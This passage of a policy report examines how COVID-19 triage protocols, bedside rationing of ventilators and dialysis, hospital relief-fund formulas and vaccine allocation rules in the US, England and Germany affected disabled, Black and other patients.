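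Such penalties were common. *No protocol and no liability* cites a survey by the Association of Bioethics Program Directors in which 38.5% of hospital protocols gave lower priority to patients expected to need more care, while only 26.9% specified that disability should not decide who got treatment. The penalties might also have hurt Black patients, who spent a median of 15 days on a ventilator in the Boston-area hospitals that Riviello and colleagues studied, compared with 8 for White patients.

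Dropping long-term life expectancy also changes the objective. Massachusetts put patient A in the previous section ahead of patient B because B had a condition likely to be fatal within five years. Tennessee's revised plan required hospitals to consider only the risk of imminent death, which would put B first because B was less acutely ill. The changes HHS announced for Pennsylvania in April did not mention life expectancy, so Pennsylvania, which settled earlier, could keep a factor that Tennessee had to give up ten weeks later.

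*Legal Issues Underlying Key Decisions Regarding Scarce Resources* (Network for Public Health Law, 2021) summarises OCR's position as a preference for individual assessments of clinical factors, "which may include age". A doctor could therefore count age as evidence about a particular patient, but a state could not refuse treatment to everyone over 80.

The agreements continued under the next administration. In May 2021 Arizona agreed to stop giving priority to younger patients and those without disabilities. Bloomberg Law's *Arizona Amends Virus Care Standards to Protect Disabled Patients* (2021) counted this as OCR's tenth deal over alleged disability discrimination in the pandemic. A year earlier, *No protocol and no liability* had listed Arizona as a state whose policy had not led to conflict with disability advocates.

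None of these agreements set a legal precedent. HHS closed the Alabama, Pennsylvania, Tennessee and Utah cases without finding anyone liable, and it described the Utah process as voluntary. The agreements are good evidence of what a federal agency thought the law required and what states would concede when asked, but no judge reviewed either. They also applied to state plans, while many hospitals had their own. Utah told hospitals to delete the same factors from their documents, and in Pennsylvania OCR reserved the right to act against any hospital that applied the revised rule in a discriminatory way.

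### The 2024 federal rule

In May 2024 HHS put part of this position into a regulation under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, the 1973 law that bars disability discrimination by recipients of federal money. The regulation took effect that July and covers medical treatment whether or not there is a crisis. Hospitals may not deny or limit treatment because of stereotypes about a patient's disability, because they judge the patient would be a burden on others, or because they believe a disabled person's life is worth less. They also may not deny treatment based on measures that discount the value of extending a disabled person's life. Doctors may still withhold treatment for a legitimate, non-discriminatory reason.

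The regulation is firmer than the informal settlements that preceded it in 2020, because it binds every recipient and not only the states that faced complaints. Texas and 16 other states sued to overturn it in September 2024, but they mainly objected to other parts of it, on gender dysphoria and on care outside institutions.

### The Massachusetts revision

The Massachusetts guidance of 7 April 2020 added points for serious existing illness. Advocates objected that such illness is more common among disabled people and racial minorities, who would therefore lose priority more often. In the version of 20 April, the state replaced this criterion with a doctor's estimate of how long the patient would live.

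The change helped some people. A patient with long-standing paralysis or well-controlled heart disease might have received 2 points under the first wording, but would receive none under the second if the doctor expected them to live at least five more years. Patients likely to die within a year would still receive 4 points.

The revision changed little for patients whose illnesses did shorten their lives, except how their points were assigned, and the new method was harder to check. Until 27 April, nurses in the six Boston-area hospitals graded each patient's illnesses from the medical record, which a colleague could have reread. From 28 April, the attending physician's forecast determined the grade.

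The phrasing of the question could change a score. The scoring table assigned 2 points if death was likely within five years, but the hospitals added 2 points whenever a doctor would not say that the patient was likely to survive beyond five years. A doctor who thought the odds were even would have called neither outcome likely, so the patient should have received no points under the table but would have received 2 under the hospitals' question.

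Riviello and colleagues followed patients only until they left hospital, so their study could not test the five-year forecasts. They found that, across both versions of the score, Black patients were nearly twice as likely as other patients to be in the lowest priority group. The revision removed the part of the problem that came from penalising illnesses regardless of how long people live with them. The rest of the problem moved into clinical judgement, so patients and their advocates could not see it by reading the rule.

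### A frailty scale in England

England's guideline body, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), corrected a similar fault within five days. In its critical care guideline of 20 March 2020, NICE had told hospitals to grade adults on admission with the Clinical Frailty Scale, which runs from 1 (very fit) to 9 (terminally ill), and to consider whether intensive care was appropriate for anyone graded 5 or above.

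The grades depend heavily on how much help a person needs. Someone who needs help with money, transport and heavy housework is a 5, and someone who depends on others for all personal care is at least a 7. Researchers developed the scale for older people, in whom growing dependence is often a sign of failing health. Dependence is not a sign of failing health in a healthy autistic man of 30 who has always needed help with money and cooking, but the guideline as written would have raised doubts about admitting him to intensive care.

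Charities and families protested, and on 25 March NICE told hospitals not to use the scale for younger people or for people with stable long-term disabilities, learning disabilities or autism. Doctors were to assess these patients individually. As in Massachusetts, a doctor's judgement replaced a bad proxy, but NICE could keep the scale for the patients it suited.

### Germany's order to legislate

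Germany had no triage statute to challenge. Its doctors relied on recommendations without legal force, first published on 25 March 2020 by DIVI, the national association for intensive care and emergency medicine. Human Rights Watch's *German Court Orders Protection of People with Disabilities in Triage Decisions* (2022) reports that the nine complainants went to court in June 2020 over the absence of federal rules. In July the court refused them an interim order because it saw no specific risk at that point that hospitals would run out of intensive care capacity.

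On 16 December 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled for eight of the nine complainants in *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021). The constitution forbids disadvantaging anyone because of disability, and the court read this as also requiring the state to protect disabled people from such treatment by others. Parliament normally has wide freedom in how it provides this protection. But the court held that parliament must act when lives are at stake and the people at risk cannot protect themselves, and parliament had done nothing about triage.

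The complainants did not have to show that a doctor had turned anyone away. The court relied on expert statements that medical staff often misjudge the lives of disabled people, and on the German Medical Association's admission that intensive care decisions may involve "subjective elements". DIVI warned that hospitals would often ration on the spot without clear criteria.

The court then assessed DIVI's recommendations much as the American advocates had assessed state plans. It accepted their main criterion, the likelihood of surviving the acute illness with intensive care, because it does not involve judging what a life is worth. It did not accept long-term survival as a criterion, because this would regularly disadvantage people whose disability shortens their life expectancy, or whose doctors merely assume that it does. The recommendations stated that pre-existing conditions and disability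 could not decide priority, but they also listed other illnesses and frailty as signs of a poor outlook without making clear that only survival of the acute illness counted. Like NICE's critics, the court worried that a frailty scale designed for other purposes might rate people as more frail because they rely on daily assistance. It did not object to scales as such and noted that they can make urgent decisions faster and more consistent.

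The court left the remedy to parliament, which could set criteria, require several people to decide together, require documentation, or improve training. The court said that human dignity forbids weighing one life against another but does not prevent a legislature from setting criteria for scarce treatment.

### The 2022 statute and its fall

Parliament responded by adding section 5c to the Infection Protection Act, in a statute dated 8 December 2022. Doctors could choose among patients only by their current and short-term probability of survival, and the statute expressly barred them from using disability, age or frailty. Two doctors, each with at least two years' experience in intensive care, had to examine the patients independently and agree. The rule applied only to shortages caused at least partly by a communicable disease.

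It also banned taking treatment from one patient to give it to another. That protected patients such as B, who could have lost a ventilator in New York. But *Für eine Neuregelung der pandemiebedingten Triage* (2024), a post on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, argued that the ban made all the other triage rules practically irrelevant. When every bed is full, doctors can compare only the patients waiting for the next free bed. If patients arrive one at a time, there may be only one waiting and no comparison to make, so order of arrival decides most cases. The argument is weaker when many patients are waiting at once, as they might be at the height of a surge.

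Fourteen doctors challenged the statute together with the Marburger Bund, a doctors' union, according to the Deutscher Behindertenrat, an alliance of disability organisations. They said it violated their freedom of conscience and freedom to practise their profession. The court decided the case on 23 September 2025 and published its order on 4 November. *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), printed in the Bundesgesetzblatt, records the ruling that section 5c was void and incompatible with the constitution's guarantee of occupational freedom.

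The Library of Congress's *Germany* (2025) shows that the court's reasoning was mostly about the division of powers. The conscience claim failed because the doctors had described their work only in general terms, without identifying a specific treatment decision. Section 5c restricted occupational freedom, which covers a doctor's choice of treatment and how to carry it out. Only a law that meets every constitutional requirement can restrict that freedom. Section 5c failed the first requirement because the constitution gives the federal parliament no power to regulate triage, and any power it does not assign belongs to the states. The federation can legislate to fight infectious disease, but according to the Deutscher Behindertenrat, the court saw section 5c as a way to manage a pandemic's consequences. Two of the eight judges dissented.

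The court found that the wrong parliament had passed the rule, so it did not examine whether the content was acceptable, including the short-term survival criterion and the ban on withdrawing treatment. The duty from 2021 still stands, but Section 5c counts as never having been in force, so Germany was again without the protection the court had ordered four years earlier.

The court said that each state could pass its own version, or the federal parliament could try to build the protection into the law on contracts between doctors and patients. Two days after publication, the federal and state disability commissioners, in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), urged the states to agree on uniform rules at once. Some states had assumed that the task was not theirs. Senat von Berlin's *Gesetzentwurf zur sogenannten Triage* (2025) records that a member of the city's parliament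 asked in January 2022 when Berlin would introduce a triage bill, and that the city's government replied that only the federation could do so. He asked again on 7 November 2025.

### Whether a rule can avoid predicting survival

Defenders of triage scores answer all these complaints by arguing that a rule meant to save lives has to predict who will live. The alternatives are a lottery or order of arrival, and both save fewer people if the predictions are better than chance. Suppose 200 patients need 100 ventilators, and anyone without one dies. Half have low SOFA scores and a 76% chance of surviving on a ventilator, and half have higher scores and a 56% chance, as in the Rochester records. Giving all the ventilators to the patients with low scores saves 76 people on average, while a lottery saves 66.

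OCR and the German court both allowed doctors to rank patients by their chance of surviving the acute illness, and neither asked for a lottery. Some disabled people will therefore still rank lower, because their conditions reduce that chance. Weak chest muscles, for example, can make it harder to recover from pneumonia. Adjusting a score for disability corrects points that wrongly suggest a higher risk of death, but it does not remove real differences in risk.

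The disagreement is over how far into the future triage rules may consider a patient's survival. A strict short-term rule treats a patient who would survive the infection but die of cancer three months later the same as one who would live for decades. Many people who accept the rest of the German court's argument would find that hard to defend. The Maryland hospitals' one-year limit is a compromise, but it requires the kind of forecast that critics distrusted.

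That distrust has two sources. First, doctors may get long-term forecasts wrong, especially for disabled patients, though good data on how long people actually live could reduce such errors. Second, the German court objected that ranking people by life expectancy means maximising lifespans instead of the number of patients who survive. Using perfectly accurate forecasts would not resolve that objection, and would disadvantage disabled people more consistently.

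## What hospitals did when they ran short, 2020 to 2022

As far as published records show, American hospitals hardly ever used the ventilator rules that disability groups and federal officials had argued over. They found or improvised more equipment, and when that was not enough, the doctors treating the patients usually chose among them. Many of those choices were about who would get dialysis or a transfer to a better-equipped hospital, which planners had given far less attention than ventilators.

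### New York City in spring 2020

New York's need was the greatest in the country that spring, but its ventilator rule, which depended on the governor declaring crisis standards of care, never took effect. *COVID-19 and Clinical Ethics* (Fins 2023) reports that the state health department discussed the rule in March and leaned towards lengthening the time between reassessments, but then issued nothing and never explained why. Fins sits on the Task Force that wrote the rule, and he ran the ethics service at a large Manhattan hospital during the surge.

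*Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) examines a hospital system that owned 263 ventilators before the pandemic, not counting anaesthesia machines. Demand rose from 28% of that stock to more than 95% in the two weeks to 31 March 2020. NYU Langone Health, where several of the paper's authors worked, received 55 ventilators from the state on 29 March.

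Hospitals also added intensive care beds. Fins's hospital went from 100 to 230, and its sister hospital at Columbia University went from 117 to 300. Hospitals cancelled elective surgery, turned operating rooms into intensive care units and adapted some ventilators to support two patients at once. Field hospitals opened in parks, and a Navy hospital ship docked in the harbour.

These measures spared most hospitals from choosing who would get a ventilator, but the improvised units did not have the usual staff. General hospital doctors worked in intensive care while paediatricians covered for them on the wards. Of the city's COVID-19 patients hospitalised between 22 March and 4 April, about 36% died. That figure does not show how many of them would have lived with normal staffing.

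The literature contains one reported case of ventilator rationing in the city that spring. Walsh and colleagues mention it in a sentence, say it followed the state guideline, and cite a 2020 article by Fins. Fins cites the same article in his later chapter when describing James Zisfein, a doctor and ethicist at a city hospital in the Bronx, so the case is probably Zisfein's. At the height of the surge, Zisfein told colleagues on a national bioethics mailing list that his hospital had mostly stopped attempting resuscitation when a patient had no chance of surviving it, even if nobody had agreed to a do-not-resuscitate order. He also cited the state guideline as support for withdrawing life-sustaining treatment, and called these withdrawals an "acknowledgment of reality, not a true triage".

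If this is the documented case, the count of one is unreliable. Zisfein wrote of withdrawals in the plural, so there may have been more than one patient. But his remark also suggests that he withdrew treatment because it was futile. That may not count as rationing, which Walsh and colleagues define as denying a resource to one patient so that another can have it.

Other hospitals changed their practice without the guideline. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported that in the last weekend of March, Elmhurst Hospital in Queens told staff that doctors would be able to rule out resuscitation or a ventilator for a COVID-19 patient on their own authority, even against the family's wishes. Yet by Fins's account, New York law did not let doctors write a do-not-resuscitate order if the patient's representatives refused consent. A patient's chances could also depend on which doctor was present.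 At another major hospital, a doctor tried to revive a man who had stopped breathing, despite a senior physician's order not to.

The most difficult shortage at Fins's hospital was of dialysis fluid, which nobody had planned for. COVID-19 damaged many patients' kidneys, and at one point the hospital had three days' supply of the fluid, which dialysis machines use to clean the blood. The kidney specialists asked the ethics service whether to give full dialysis to the patients most likely to survive or reduced dialysis to a larger number. The service recommended reduced dialysis, hoping that more fluid would arrive. The SOFA-based rules for ventilators instead put the patients with the best prospects first, but a ventilator is much harder to divide than a supply of fluid.

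### Rationing without a protocol

Hospitals elsewhere had experiences similar to New York's. *US Clinicians' Experiences and Perspectives on Resource Limitation and Patient Care* (Butler, Wong and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with 61 clinicians in 15 states in April and May 2020. None said that their institution had formally moved to crisis standards. Some had helped design triage teams that would receive only limited information about each patient, to avoid bias. But those teams would start work only if the hospital declared a crisis, and in the meantime hospitals ran short of dialysis machines, catheters and nurses.

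The doctors treating the patients therefore made the choices. One interviewee described three patients who needed dialysis when only one could have it. The chief medical officer went round with the treating doctors and picked one, and the interviewee called the result "pretty arbitrary". In a southern intensive care unit with five or six candidates, dialysis went to a 35-year-old with no other illnesses. A doctor in the Northeast had three or four patients in their sixties, all diabetic and short of oxygen, with similar blood tests, and resorted to comparing how low their oxygen was, their ages and their other illnesses. Elsewhere, staff shortened or postponed sessions so that nobody went without, which one clinician described as "everybody gets a little bit of bad care".

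Federal officials were then pressing states to remove age and existing illness from their written rules or to use them more carefully. The doctors kept using both factors at the bedside, because most did not think of what they were doing as rationing. One explained that a doctor who judges that a particular man is "clearly not going to make it" is practising medicine, whereas a doctor who applies a committee's written criteria is rationing. The patient who goes without dialysis is in the same position either way. A survey asking doctors whether they had rationed care would therefore miss many of these cases.

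Written plans were often secret. One health system never shared its triage protocol with its whole medical staff. At a southern hospital, administrators told doctors that a plan existed but would not let them see it, so one doctor wrote a protocol and sent it to the administrators, who never gave a real answer. Another southern doctor thought fear of being accused of rationing had made colleagues slower to suggest stopping treatment that was not working, which would have kept machines and beds in use for longer.

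Most of the interviewees worked in academic hospitals, over 60% were on the Pacific coast, and the researchers found many of them through colleagues. The interviews are good evidence that such choices were made, and of how doctors reasoned about them, but they can't show how common the choices were.

Los Angeles County rationed care explicitly. On 4 January 2021, with hospitals full, the county's emergency medical services agency told ambulance crews not to take adults in cardiac arrest to hospital if the crew could not restart the heart at the scene. It also told them to save oxygen by giving it only to patients whose blood oxygen saturation was below 90%. These were allocation rules, although they did not rank patients or require a triage committee. Few patients whose hearts do not restart at the scene survive, so the first instruction probably caused few deaths, and it freed ambulances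 and emergency beds. The instructions were public, so people could object to them, which they could not do with a doctor's private choice among dialysis patients.

### Arizona, Idaho and Alaska

A few states activated crisis standards. Arizona's health department did so on 29 June 2020, which gave hospitals official permission to rank patients for scarce treatment under rules that still favoured younger patients. How far hospitals used this permission is poorly documented.

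Idaho's Department of Health and Welfare activated crisis standards for the north of the state in early September 2021 and for the whole state on 16 September. Alaska's largest hospital, Providence in Anchorage, adopted crisis standards in mid-September, about a week before the state did. Both states' rules allowed hospitals to withhold a ventilator from one patient in favour of another, or to take one away. Alaska's rules ranked patients using the same SOFA cut-offs as New York's guideline, which New York never activated.

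Permission to ration seems to have changed little in Idaho. *Experiences of US Clinicians Contending With Health Care Resource Scarcity* (Butler, Wightman and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 23 clinicians in four states between December 2020 and December 2021. Four of them were in Idaho. One of the four said that the triage committee at their institution never met to rank patients, and that beds went to whoever came first or was "lucky enough to get that first phone call in" when a bed opened. Another, who had helped write the guidelines, said they were meant to spread the distress of these decisions, but that it fell on bedside doctors. Patients who wanted resuscitation got at least one attempt whatever their prognosis, even though adrenaline was scarce.

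As Emanuel and colleagues had warned, first come, first served put patients who lived far from a large hospital at a disadvantage. One Idaho clinician asked a transfer centre to bring in a rural patient who needed dialysis and offered to treat the patient in a corridor, but a supervisor refused two hours later. Another clinician pointed out that a less ill patient four hours away, in a small hospital that could not treat them, might be in more danger than a sicker patient who had already arrived. Ranking the two by SOFA score would have missed this, because the score measures only organ function.

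Only four Idaho clinicians were interviewed, so some of the state's other hospitals may have used their committees. None of the 23 interviewees worked in Alaska or Arizona.

### England's unissued score

In spring 2020, officials in England considered a draft national triage score that added up points for age, frailty and existing illness to help decide who should go to intensive care, but they never issued it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has since published the undated draft, *Covid-19 Decision Support Tool*, with its evidence.

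The Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, reported on the health services in March 2026. Its *Module 3 Report 'In Brief' summary* (2026) concludes that hospitals came close to collapse. England had avoided an official score, but the summary found that some patients still did not get into intensive care "despite their serious condition". It also describes reports that staff imposed do-not-resuscitate notices inappropriately, and some families learned of a notice only after the patient had died or gone home.

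In the Inquiry's report, *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems*, Hallett asks the four UK governments to publish a shared framework for allocating adult intensive care if it is ever full. She does not recommend reviving the draft or adopting any other particular score. The governments should consult the public on the framework, set clear triggers for its use and spell out doctors' legal duties. They should also review it against patient data during a pandemic and publish an evaluation of any use. The evaluation is the main addition to the Institute of Medicine's 2009 advice. A plan for this work was due within six months, by September 2026.

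### Why officials held back

Fins can only suggest reasons for New York's inaction. One is that adding beds was politically easier than admitting that the state was running out of them. Another is that the guideline's timetable was meant for influenza, but a COVID-19 patient could need a ventilator for a month, and nobody had tested the longer timetable that officials discussed.

Legal risk affected doctors and officials differently. Doctors wanted a declaration partly because they expected it to protect them legally. Fins and his colleagues remembered the legal danger doctors faced in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, and they found New York's new immunity law unclear on resuscitation. Even a declaration might not have reassured doctors. One in Idaho doubted that crisis standards would carry much weight in court. A governor who activated a rule took responsibility for its contents while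 the federal Office for Civil Rights was investigating other states' rules.

The public's likely reaction also discouraged hospitals. One doctor in the 2020 interviews called rationing "potentially taboo" and expected newspapers to report on any hospital that admitted to it.

Officials also had trouble telling when the supply had run out. A hospital that refuses someone a ventilator on Monday has made a terrible mistake if 55 more ventilators arrive on Tuesday, or if a hospital across the city already had a spare one. Staff shortages are even harder to define. A member of one triage team asked how anyone would know that no nurse was available, when the hospital could ask the nurse on duty to stay another 12 hours. In Idaho, intensive care doctors thought the state was in crisis well before their administrators agreed. The UK Inquiry proposes tying the trigger for rationing to a national measure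 of the strain on intensive care, which would also show where there were beds to share.

Fins calls New York's inaction an abdication. He accepts that a triage rule can discriminate but argues that unregulated choices are more dangerous, because bias can enter them without anyone being accountable. Intensive care directors in the city gave his account some support. According to Relias Media's *Experts Revisit Processes Surrounding Crisis Standards of Care*, some of them observed that frontline staff had applied crisis standards subjectively at the bedside. *Crisis Standards of Care* (Toner, Mukherjee and Hanfling, 2020) drew on those directors' experience and recommended that officials declare crisis standards formally and quickly, and name the resource in short supply. Naming the resource would have helped with dialysis fluid, which ran low in hospitals that still had ventilators.

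A declaration might not have been enough, since Idaho made one and some of its doctors still made rationing decisions alone. A declaration allows hospitals to use a rule, but they also need people with time to apply it and up-to-date information about beds elsewhere. Butler and colleagues concluded that plans to keep bedside doctors out of rationing had proved unworkable, and that these doctors should instead help write the plans and receive training and legal protection.

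### Missing outcomes and missing records

Hospitals rarely used the written rules, so there are almost no real outcomes by which to judge them. The outcomes of the informal choices are hard to trace, because doctors who did not believe they were rationing had no reason to list the patients they passed over. A medical record might show that a patient's dialysis started two days late without showing who had the machine in the meantime. So nobody can say whether choosing by age and existing illness saved more lives than a SOFA ranking or a lottery would have, or whether it put disabled or Black patients at a greater disadvantage.

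This undocumented practice is the human baseline for any automated system that allocates care. Comparing such a system with the protocols would make doctors look more consistent than they were, because most followed no set rule. Software with accurate data from every hospital in the region might rank patients better than a tired doctor who knows only the patients on one ward, and it could record each ranking. But doctors also stretched dialysis fluid, borrowed machines and, in one case, 3D-printed a connector that let a dialysis machine produce its own fluid. Measures like these kept most hospitals from having to choose between patients, and a system that treated the number of machines as fixed would have missed them.

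## Federal and state formulas for relief money and vaccine doses, 2020 to 2021

Hospitals rarely used their ventilator rules, but federal officials applied formulas for relief money and vaccine doses as soon as they had any to distribute. The formulas divided them among institutions and places rather than among individual patients, so people could lose out because of where they lived or which hospital they used, without anyone assessing their case.

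### Relief money in proportion to revenue

In spring 2020 Congress set aside $175 billion for hospitals, doctors and other health care providers, to cover the costs of treating COVID-19 or replace income lost in the pandemic. Congress let HHS, the federal health department, choose the formula but told it to use the most efficient payment systems practicable, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Targeted Provider Relief Funds Allocated to Hospitals Had Some Differences* (2023).

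HHS divided the first $50 billion among providers by past revenue, under a rule set out in its *CARES Act Provider Relief Fund*. Providers that billed Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, received 2% of their 2018 net patient revenue, or their losses for March and April 2020 if those were smaller. HHS sent out $30 billion on 10 April in proportion to Medicare payments, then used the other $20 billion to make the totals more proportional to revenue from all sources.

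A hospital's revenue depends on its prices as well as how many patients it treats, and private insurers pay hospitals about twice Medicare's rates on average. *Distribution of CARES Act Funding Among Hospitals* (Schwartz and Damico, 2020) applied the formula to 4,564 hospitals. The formula gave $44,321 per bed to the tenth of hospitals that relied most on private insurance and $20,710 to the tenth that relied on it least. The first group had also been in better financial health, with an average operating margin of 4.2%, compared with −9.0% for the second.

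Two invented hospitals show how this happens. They treat the same number of patients, but B has twice as many with COVID-19.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Privately insured patients, at $20,000 each | 7,000 | 1,000 |
| Medicare patients, at $10,000 each | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Yearly revenue | $170 million | $110 million |
| Relief at 2% of revenue | $3.4 million | $2.2 million |
| COVID-19 patients | 200 | 400 |
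| Relief per COVID-19 patient | $17,000 | $5,500 |

Revenue can also understate need because Black patients typically receive less treatment for a given diagnosis, as NBER's *Racial Disparities in COVID-19 Hospital Funding* explains. If hospital B's patients received a tenth less treatment for the same illnesses, its revenue would fall to $99 million and its relief to about $2 million. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues had found the same fault in the algorithm that used spending as a proxy for illness.

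### Counties with more Black residents

Obermeyer then examined the relief formula with Pragya Kakani, Amitabh Chandra and Sendhil Mullainathan in a 2020 research letter in *JAMA*. They estimated the relief going to 3,124 counties and compared it with each county's COVID-19 burden and its hospitals' finances. The average was $411 per resident, according to KVIA's *Covid-19 relief fund allocation may shortchange Black communities, new research suggests*. Counties with the highest shares of Black residents received $506 per resident, compared with $380 elsewhere, according to the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness' *Allocation of COVID-19 Relief Funding to Disproportionately Black Counties* (2020).

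The researchers' criticism is compatible with those two figures, which seem to show the opposite of a shortfall, because it concerned counties that received the same amount. Among these, the counties with more Black residents had more COVID-19 and hospitals in worse financial condition. As Kakani put it in Bloomberg's *U.S. Covid Funding Flaw Shortchanges Hospitals in Black Communities*, "You shouldn't need to be in worse health to get the same funding."

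The letter relied largely on payments estimated from the formula and on hospital cost reports from 2015, so its dollar figures are approximate. Later studies of money actually allocated had mixed results. *Equity and the uneven distribution of federal COVID-19 relief funds* (2021) covered 2,709 hospitals and found that those serving communities with a very high share of Black residents received meaningfully more. The HHS Office of Inspector General studied later rounds aimed at particular kinds of hospital. Outside rural areas, communities more than 15% Black received 32% more per person than those under 5% Black, while communities more than 15% Hispanic received 6% less than those under 5% Hispanic. In rural areas, the gap for Hispanic communities was 16%. These findings don't refute the letter, because a community can receive more than average and still get too little for its needs.

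The inspectors could not check any of the first $50 billion. HHS had paid parent companies, so no data exist on how much each hospital in a larger system was allocated.

HHS defended its use of revenue as the quickest measure that worked for providers of every size and type. It told CNN that it had delivered $62 billion in 40 days and that other approaches would have taken much longer. This defence is fair for April 2020, when hospitals were losing income from cancelled operations. Past revenue is a reasonable proxy for that lost income, but a poor one for the cost of treating COVID-19, which was the other purpose Congress had named.

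The need for speed is a weaker excuse for the later rounds of relief money. HHS paid some of that money according to COVID-19 admissions, and *Association Between COVID-19 Relief Funds and Hospital Characteristics in the US* (Cantor, Qureshi and colleagues, 2021) found that hospitals with more cases received more of it, as did academic hospitals with more assets. But Obermeyer pointed out that HHS allocated the fund for rural hospitals according to revenue, or substitutes such as total expenses and number of beds, even though the country had detailed data on case counts and the strain on hospitals.

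### Tiberius and the adult-population rule

Operation Warp Speed, the joint HHS and Defense Department programme to develop and deliver vaccines, also chose a simple formula, which it ran on Tiberius, a software platform built with the data-mining company Palantir. The Department of Defense's *Tiberius Platform Aids COVID-19 Logistics, Delivery* explains that 64 states, territories and large cities would each receive doses in proportion to their population over 18, and would then use the platform to choose where the doses went.

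VentureBeat's *COVID-19 vaccine distribution algorithms may cement health care inequalities* describes the weekly allocation cycle. On Thursday, manufacturers reported how much vaccine they would have for the coming week. On Friday, officials subtracted a small safety stock and ran the algorithm on census estimates. States finalised their orders on Saturday, and deliveries arrived on Monday. In a week with 3 million doses to divide, a state with 2% of the country's adults would get 60,000.

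The health secretary, Alex Azar, called the rule the fairest and most consistent approach and said, "We thought it best to keep it simple" (Johnson and Forster, 2020, *Vaccine rollout could ease crisis, but who gets it first?*). The rule required no forecast of where the virus would spread next, and states had little to dispute besides the census figures.

A formula based on population can give the same number of doses to states with very different needs. Suppose two states each have a million adults and receive 50,000 doses. If one has 50,000 residents over 75 and the other has 100,000, the first can give a dose to every resident over 75, while the second has enough for only half of them. The federal formula for flu vaccine in 2009 had the same weakness.

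The formula was simple for the federal government but left the complicated planning to states. San Jose Inside's *Where do coronavirus vaccine doses go and who gets them*, a reprinted New York Times article, reports that states had to make separate delivery plans each week for their Pfizer and Moderna quotas, even when both were going to the same clinic. Michelle Fiscus, who ran Tennessee's vaccination programme, said her team at first planned deliveries with sticky notes on a large paper map. States had warned the previous autumn that weekly allotments would make it hard to plan a months-long campaign. Oklahoma officials found that a federal formula had overestimated how many doses nursing homes needed, and they moved the surplus to other people over 65.

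Some health officials and researchers called Tiberius a black box. Officials had described its rule, which fits in one sentence, but had not published the full method or how they estimated the supply. Rebecca Weintraub, a Harvard doctor who studied the state plans, asked why states were not receiving the number of doses they expected. HHS replied that 99.9% of state orders had arrived on schedule, but states could order only what Tiberius had allotted them, so the figure did not explain the discrepancy.

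### The December shortfall

Vaccination began on 14 December 2020, and within days governors in more than a dozen states said their next Pfizer shipment would be smaller than promised. MPR News' *General sorry for 'miscommunication' over vaccine shipments to states* (2020) reports that Minnesota's second-week allotment fell from 58,000 doses to 33,150. Washington's governor said his state would get 40% less than projected, according to KFF Health News' *Operation Warp Speed chief takes blame for vaccine distribution error*.

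On 19 December General Gustave Perna, who was in charge of distribution, apologised and said he had approved the forecasts himself. The forecasts included doses that Pfizer had made but could not yet release, because each batch needed quality and sterility tests. Moncef Slaoui, the programme's chief scientific adviser, attributed the mistake to an overlooked two-day lag before shipping, while HHS said the tests could take up to a month. An NPR investigation carried by the public radio station WGCU (2021) found that Pfizer's first contract was another cause, because it required so little reporting of delays that the government did not know how many doses were coming. Pfizer disputes this and says it was fully transparent.

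The algorithm had divided the doses correctly but started from the wrong total, so a state could receive its proper share and still have far too few doses for the clinics it had planned. *COVID-19 Vaccines*, by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), notes that this hurt rural communities in particular. Places without a hospital might use mobile vans or recreation centres, and they needed to know in advance when doses would arrive.

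Federal announcements in January added to the confusion. On 12 January Azar said the government was releasing its whole supply instead of holding back second doses, which led some state officials to expect larger shipments. Three days later he said there was no stockpile of second doses. He had also announced a new formula, based on how many of its doses each state had used and how many of its residents were 65 or older. By 11 February officials were again saying they would allocate doses by adult population.

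### Who set the order within states

The federal formula set only the number of doses each state received. In December 2020, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, a panel that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), recommended the order in which people should be vaccinated, and the CDC's director adopted the recommendation.

| Phase | Groups |
|---|---|
| 1a | Health care workers; residents of long-term care facilities |
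| 1b | People aged 75 and over; frontline essential workers such as police officers, teachers and grocery staff |
| 1c | People aged 65 to 74; people aged 16 to 64 with high-risk conditions; other essential workers |

The list combines several objectives. Vaccinating people over 75 prevents the most deaths per dose, while vaccinating grocery staff protects people who cannot stay at home and keeps services running. The CDC counted about 49 million people in phase 1b, who needed 98 million doses. That was about 12 weeks of the national supply at the average rate of release between December and mid-February.

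States could ignore the federal priority list for vaccines. In New Hampshire, the governor's office and the health department had the final say, according to *Ensuring Equitable COVID-19 Vaccine Allocation in New Hampshire*. Oregon put teachers ahead of older people, and New Jersey put smokers ahead of teachers. New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania were in conflicting phases of their rollouts at the same time, which caused mass confusion, according to *An Examination of US COVID-19 Vaccine Distribution*. Hospitals decided which of their own staff to vaccinate first, and Stanford used an algorithm to do this.

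Azar also changed the federal advice on 12 January, urging states to immediately vaccinate everyone aged 65 and over, as well as younger people with a documented illness. This made millions more people eligible before more doses were available. Some local health departments had done little or no planning for the change.

### California's switch to age

In late January 2021 the California Department of Public Health announced that it would decide eligibility mainly by age, and the main argument for this was speed. By 30 December 2020 the federal government had distributed about 12.4 million doses nationally, but clinics had given only 2.8 million, according to GAO's *Vaccine distribution, supply chain, testing still present challenges federal pandemic response*. Clinic staff can check age on an identity card, but verifying an occupation or an illness takes longer. *Evaluation of COVID-19 vaccine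 implementation in a large safety net health system* reports that staff in Los Angeles County's public health system struggled to check eligibility by occupation, and that federal and county definitions of chronic illness differed for a time. At the end of a session, staff sometimes had to choose between wasting the last doses in a vial and giving them to people who were not yet eligible.

Age is also a good proxy for the risk of death. *Place-Based Vaccine Distribution*, from the University of California, San Francisco, examined deaths from COVID-19 among Californians up to November 2020, excluding health workers and nursing home residents. People aged 65 and over accounted for 73% of these deaths. The share was 88% among White Californians but 62% among Latino Californians, who accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths under 65. The university's epidemiologists suggested keeping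 the age rule statewide but relaxing it in neighbourhoods with high transmission. A home address is almost as easy to check as an age, and a clinic in such a neighbourhood could vaccinate a low-paid worker's whole household at once.

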